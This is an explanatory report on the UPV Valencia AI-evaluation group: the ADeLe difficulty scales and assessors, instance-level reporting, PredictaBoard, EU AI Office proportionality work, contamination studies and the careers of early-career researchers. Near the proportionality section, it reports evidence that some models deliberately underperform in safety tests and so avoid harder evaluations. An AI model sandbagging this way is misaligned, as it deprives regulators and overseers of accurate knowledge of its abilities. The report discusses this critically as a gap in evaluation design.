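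The last two rubrics cover other reasons a task may be hard. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in sources such as textbooks or the internet, and it helps to account for data contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the task. Ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than one sum, although they require no more mathematical ability. The researchers also record a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess will be wrong (75% for a question with four options).

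The researchers then had the language model GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. These ratings show that some benchmarks test something other than their stated subject. The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for instance, is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also place considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

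To build an ability profile, the researchers run an AI model on the rated instances. For each scale, they group the instances by level, leave out any with a higher demand on another scale, and plot the success rate at each level. They fit an S-shaped curve to these rates and take the level where it crosses 50% as the model's ability on that scale.

LLaMA 3.1 405B, for example, answered 62% of 3,785 natural science instances correctly, and its ability estimated from them was 4.3. If a tester added 500 copies of the hardest instances, its accuracy would fall below 40% but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, this estimate does not depend on which other models take the test.

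The researchers profiled 15 models. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size. Those trained to reason step by step were better at logic, working with numbers, identifying relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 instances tested the last ability.

A profile can explain a failure as well as predict it. In an invented example, a hospital wants to use a model to calculate a child's drug dose from a long referral letter. The task rates 3 for applied science, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 4 for identifying relevant information, with lower demands elsewhere. The model's abilities on these scales are 4.5, 4 and 3. Its abilities in applied science and quantitative reasoning exceed the task's demands, but it is likely to pick the wrong details from the letter. Under the item response formula with a = 1, an ability of 3 against a demand of 4 gives a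 27% chance of success.

If a nurse first removes the irrelevant pages, the demand for identifying relevant information might fall to 2. The highest demand would then be applied science, at 3, and a model with an ability of 4.5 would have about an 82% chance of success. So the hospital could make the task feasible without changing the model.

### How well it predicts

To make predictions, the researchers trained an assessor for each AI model, a random forest that estimates the chance of success from an instance's 19 numbers. They compared it with two assessors that use the text of the question. One is a random forest that uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the words. The other is a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

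The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. The first number in each cell is the area under the ROC curve, with successes as the positive cases (0.5 is no better than chance). The second is calibration error (lower is better).

| Test instances | ADeLe ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.04 |
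| From new tasks | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.79 / 0.08 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 / 0.04 | 0.48 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings rank successes and failures no better than the fine-tuned model does, but they are better calibrated and need much less computing power. Training takes 4 seconds per AI model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model, though someone has to pay for the ratings first.

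The ratings' advantage over the fine-tuned assessor grows on new benchmarks, but less so for reasoning models. For GPT-4o, the ratings score 0.83 and the assessor 0.74. For o1, the strongest model in the study, they score 0.71 and 0.70, and only calibration clearly favours the ratings. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's leading models are much stronger than o1, so without harder questions we can't assume that the method predicts these models' failures equally well.

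UPV's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* (2026) uses a different, simpler measure, reporting around 90% accuracy in predicting whether a model will solve a new task. This figure needs a baseline for comparison. o1 answered 84% of the instances correctly, so always predicting success would be right 84% of the time for that model.

### The rater and the scales

GPT-4o produced all the ratings, so its mistakes could affect both the profiles and the predictions. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, a structured way of reaching agreement. GPT-4o's match with that consensus averaged 0.86. The preprint describes this number as an index of agreement in one place and as a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a rater who always scored one level too high could still have a perfect rank correlation.

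The predictions are better evidence that the ratings are meaningful, since random ratings would not help on unseen benchmarks. Any bias in GPT-4o's ratings toward what it finds hard itself is probably small. It was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks, but LLaMA 3.1 405B was almost as predictable (0.88 against 0.87). A more serious concern is whether a rater can judge tasks far beyond its own ability. *Scales++* (2025), a method from other researchers for choosing smaller sets of test questions, also uses GPT-4o to rate questions on 16 of the scales.

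The choice of 18 scales is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers adapted the ability scales from earlier work on human and animal psychology and AI, and added the knowledge scales themselves. Some scales overlap heavily in the data. For example, the conceptualisation and abstraction scale correlates strongly with the one for logical reasoning. Six scales predict almost as well as the full set, so the predictive results can't show that 18 is the right number. The argument for using all 18 is that they give more detailed explanations.

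Because the ratings stop at 5+, any ability estimate above 5 depends partly on an artificial point that the researchers added when fitting the curves. The point assumes zero success at level 20 and has half of the total weight. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for tasks that reach the current maximum. They also want to extend the scales to images and robotics, and to tendencies that affect safety or fairness.

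## Where did Wout Schellaert, Yael Moros-Daval and the other early-career researchers go?

Wout Schellaert, the second author of Zhou's 2024 *Nature* paper, moved from doctoral research at the UPV to the EU AI Office. Yael Moros-Daval and Behzad Mehrbakhsh were still doctoral students in Valencia in April 2026. Pablo A. M. Casares, a former intern, works on quantum algorithms and helped set up a course on AI evaluation.

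### Schellaert's move to the AI Office

Schellaert has a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from Ghent University in Belgium, according to an undated biography from the Leverhulme Centre (LCFI). His doctoral research at the UPV was about anticipating what AI systems will be able to do. He also advised companies and policy-making bodies on AI evaluation.

The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) listed him among the AI Office's staff on 19 February 2026, the latest confirmation of his post. Public sources don't show when he joined the Office or whether he completed his doctorate. In June 2026 he was still a contributor to AI Evaluation (2026), a monthly newsletter that Hernández-Orallo founded.

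Schellaert helped start the group's work on assessors. He, Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed introduced the idea in a 2022 conference paper, *Training on the Test Set*.

### Publishing every result

Assessors learn from results for each instance. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a 2023 article in *Science*, called on researchers to publish these results. Ryan Burnell was its first author and Schellaert its second, and the other fourteen included Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and Murray Shanahan. The article criticized average scores, as the group did, and also objected that the detailed results behind the averages are rarely available.

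In an invented example, a model reads 1,000 medical scans and gets 920 (92%) right. It is right on 864 of the 900 scans from a new type of scanner (96%), but only 56 of the 100 from an old one (56%). A clinic with only the old scanner would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on its scans if it relied on the 92% average.

The developer could publish a separate average for each scanner, but only if it had thought that scanners might be a problem. If it publishes the result for each scan, others can regroup the results by patient age, hospital or anything else on record.

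Published questions may end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can avoid this by releasing each question's features and result without its text, but then outsiders can't check whether the answer key is right.

The EvalEval Coalition has since taken up the idea. It has proposed a standard format for evaluation results and is collecting them in a shared dataset, as the February issue of AI Evaluation reported. Sharing results also saves money, because many tests now have AI agents carry out long tasks and are expensive to repeat.

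### Predicting language models

Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo tested assessors on language models in *Analysing the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025. They used more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests that hundreds of researchers built together. The assessors predicted success on individual instances better than the models' own confidence did, and the method worked for models of different sizes, according to Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*

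An assessor can predict whether a model will be right better than the model's own confidence does, because it learns from the model's record. Suppose a model is 90% confident on every question of one kind but gets only 40% of them right. Its expected Brier score is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. An assessor trained on enough past results would predict 0.4 each time, for a better score of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. This advantage depends on new questions resembling the old ones, as the later ADeLe results showed.

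*PredictaBoard* (2025), by Pacchiardi, Schellaert and five others, is a benchmark that scores a language model together with its assessor, which can reject questions it predicts the model will get wrong. The benchmark measures how many questions the assessor has to reject to keep the error rate on the rest below a chosen limit.

Under this kind of scoring, the more accurate model can lose. Suppose model A gets 85 of 100 questions right, but its assessor is no better than chance. Model B gets only 75 right, but its assessor rejects 30 questions, 20 of which B would have got wrong. B then makes 5 mistakes in 70 answers, an error rate of about 7%. If the limit is 10%, B meets it, while A's expected error rate stays at 15% however many questions its assessor rejects. If the limit is 20%, A can answer every question, while B still has to reject some. This is why PredictaBoard compares pairs of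 models and assessors at several limits.

A low score doesn't prove that a model is unpredictable, because a better assessor might predict the same model well. The researchers ran only illustrative experiments with simple assessors and hope the benchmark will encourage others to build better ones.

### How much testing can a regulator demand?

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models' systemic risks, and EU law requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) examines what proportionality means for tests of AI models. The article grew out of AI Office workshops. Nine of its 22 authors worked at the Office, including Schellaert, and Hernández-Orallo is also an author. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the article isn't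 Commission policy. The author list is alphabetical after the first two names, so Schellaert's place at the end doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

To be proportionate, an evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it provides enough information about a specific risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria for this:

- it reflects real-world conditions
- it can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance
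- it is closely tied to the risk in question
- it follows good measurement practice

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Balancing means weighing the information against the burden, given how risky the model seems and how large the provider is.

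Suppose the regulator could score information from 0 to 100 and set a minimum of 50. A €10,000 quiz that scores 30 would be unsuitable. An €80,000 test that scores 55 would be unnecessary if a €50,000 test scores 60. The regulator would have to weigh the €50,000 test against a €500,000 one that scores 90.

In practice there is no such score, because one evaluation may be more realistic and another better at detecting small changes. If the €80,000 test is more realistic, the regulator can no longer rule it out on the basis of the cheaper test. When more kinds of information matter, the regulator can reject fewer evaluations as unnecessary and has to rely more on judgement. Mougan and colleagues accept that some judgement will always remain, and call for research on how to measure both information and burden.

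Their case study is about an attacker who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. They compare three existing tests:

| Test | What it offers | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code with artificially added weaknesses, so failure is more informative than success | Low |
| BountyBench | Conditions closer to expert work, with a wider range of tasks across an attack | Higher, as it needs several systems |
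| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of weaknesses, which gives firmer statistics | Apparently the highest |

Success rates vary more by chance when there are fewer tasks. A 20% success rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 40 tasks, compared with about 1 point on 1,000 tasks.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that all three tests can be necessary, because each can be the least burdensome way to get a certain level of information. They suggest that a regulator could start with HonestCyberEval and require the other two only if there are signs of higher risk. Their comparison is qualitative, with no measured costs or scores.

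Starting with a simple test is safe only if a model that fails it really lacks the ability. According to AI Evaluation, the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* pointed to evidence that some models have begun to underperform deliberately in safety tests. Such a model could fail the simple test and never be given the demanding ones. Mougan and colleagues require the failure to be convincing and unambiguous, but the case study doesn't explain how to check whether it was deliberate.

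Some of this resembles Schellaert's doctoral work. An assessor also avoids a resource-intensive run by first making a prediction that needs few resources, and a test that can detect small changes in performance resembles a question with high discrimination in item response theory. The legal question is new, as is the attention to how a model's output could lead to harm. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to document how informative and burdensome their evaluations are, but they leave out the 2023 article's main demand, that researchers publish the result for each instance.

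### Moros-Daval and the difficulty of new questions

UPV described Yael Moros-Daval as a doctoral student on 2 April 2026. There is no public sign of a completed thesis or a later post. Moros-Daval's page in a database of computer science authors lists at least eight papers and datasets from 2022 to 2025, including both of Zhou's *Nature* studies. One of the earliest papers, which researchr lists under a 2022 workshop, proposed a way to classify the instruments researchers use to evaluate AI. Zhou and Hernández-Orallo were among the co-authors.

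Moros-Daval's main first-author paper is *Language Task Difficulty Prediction through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features*, written with Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo for the 2024 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. A language model annotates each question with general properties, called meta-features, and a second model predicts the question's difficulty from them. Unlike item response theory, this method can estimate the difficulty of a question that no system has attempted.

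For example, the annotations might count the steps of reasoning and the negations in a question. Suppose that past results give the formula

difficulty = −1 + 0.8 × steps + 0.5 × negations

A new question with two steps and one negation would have a difficulty of 1.1. Under the item response formula with a = 1, a system of ability 2 would have about a 71% chance of answering it correctly. The annotations also suggest why the question is hard, which a difficulty estimate alone would not.

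ADeLe, which Moros-Daval also worked on, uses a language model in a similar way. Unlike a single difficulty value, its separate scales allow for models with different weaknesses.

### Mehrbakhsh, Romero-Alvarado and Casares

UPV described Behzad Mehrbakhsh as a doctoral student at ValgrAI and VRAIN in April 2026. He studies data contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Researchers often look for it by rewording questions and checking whether the model's score falls. His 2024 paper with three co-authors, *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, examines what else could explain such a fall. For example, if a model's score falls by 10 points, but models that never saw the original questions also score 6 points lower on the reworded ones, only 4 points of the fall suggest contamination.

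His *Contamination Budget* (2025), with Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, is about trade-offs between the breadth, depth and difficulty of contamination. With a budget of 1,000 leaked copies, for instance, a training set could contain 1,000 questions once each or 100 questions ten times each. Difficulty matters because a model that would already get 90 of 100 easy questions right can gain at most 10 correct answers from having seen them. On 100 hard questions, of which it would get 20 right, it could gain up to 80.

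Daniel Romero-Alvarado listed VRAIN as his affiliation in February 2025, and there is no public confirmation of a later post. He, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo studied what an assessor should learn to predict. For example, if a model estimates households' energy use and the user cares about the squared error of each estimate, the assessor can be trained to predict squared error directly, or to predict another measure of error that is then converted to squared error. They compared these two approaches.

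One alternative was the logistic error, which rises quickly for small errors and then levels off. For an error of size e, it is

L = 2 / (1 + exp(−Be)) − 1, where B = ln 3 / (mean size of the model's errors)

An average error gives 0.5, and an error three times as large gives about 0.93, less than twice as much. Squaring the errors would make the larger one count nine times as much, so a few extreme cases can dominate the assessor's training. These cases are often largely due to chance, and the assessor can learn little from them.

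Across 20 prediction problems with data in tables, the logistic error was the best training target for predicting errors in numerical estimates, even when the user cared about a different measure. Training the assessor to predict the direction of an error as well as its size didn't generally help. For classifiers, a logarithmic score was a useful training target for predicting two other scores. One assessor might therefore serve users who care about different measures, but the experiments did not include language models.

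Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares co-wrote *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* and the ADeLe paper, but his main job is in quantum computing. *Pablo Moreno*, an undated profile from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes him as a quantum algorithm scientist at the company Xanadu. It also lists a master's degree in theoretical physics from Oxford and a former part-time communications job at FAR.AI. In an undated forum comment as PabloAMC, he mentioned an earlier internship with Hernández-Orallo and recommended the group to someone who wanted to work on AI safety in Spain.

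UPV's April 2026 announcement also names Kexin Jiang-Chen, another co-author of the ADeLe paper, as a VRAIN researcher. The wording is unclear about whether Jiang-Chen is also a doctoral student.

### The International Programme on AI Evaluation

Casares helped set up the International Programme on AI Evaluation, which first ran from February to May 2026. José Hernández-Orallo is its founder and director, according to his University of Cambridge page. ValgrAI sponsored the programme, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded it, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, provided administrative support.

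The programme received more than 600 applications for 40 fully funded places, according to *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, an account by a doctoral student who took part (Mason-Williams, 2026). It therefore accepted under 7% of applicants. The May issue of AI Evaluation (2026) put the number who reached the final week at "30+", so some participants may not have finished.

ValgrAI's *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* lists 150 hours for the programme: 90 online, 20 of hands-on courses and 40 in Valencia during the final week. Participants earn an expert diploma worth 15 European credits, a quarter of a typical one-year master's degree. The organisers planned the first year as a pilot for a full master's.

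Casares's announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, explains that people use "evaluation" for very different methods, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, and often don't know how to combine them. The ten modules therefore range from metrics and experimental design to interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), AI control, regulation and effects on society. One module, on "construct-based evaluation", is close to the group's own research because it covers measuring underlying abilities rather than scores on particular tests. Each module includes a small practical project, and participants finish by working in teams on an original evaluation. Mason-Williams presented work with Microsoft Research on how differences in models' behaviour affect their performance on reasoning tasks.

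The programme also held open seminars. Tom Dietterich gave one on estimating uncertainty, and Joel Leibo, who co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article, gave another on evaluating multi-agent systems.

Hernández-Orallo directed the programme, but public sources do not confirm which of the group's members and alumni taught on it. ValgrAI lists the UPV, Princeton and the EU AI Office among the institutions that supplied teachers. Martínez-Plumed, Zhou and Schellaert have posts at these places, but this alone doesn't show that any of them taught.
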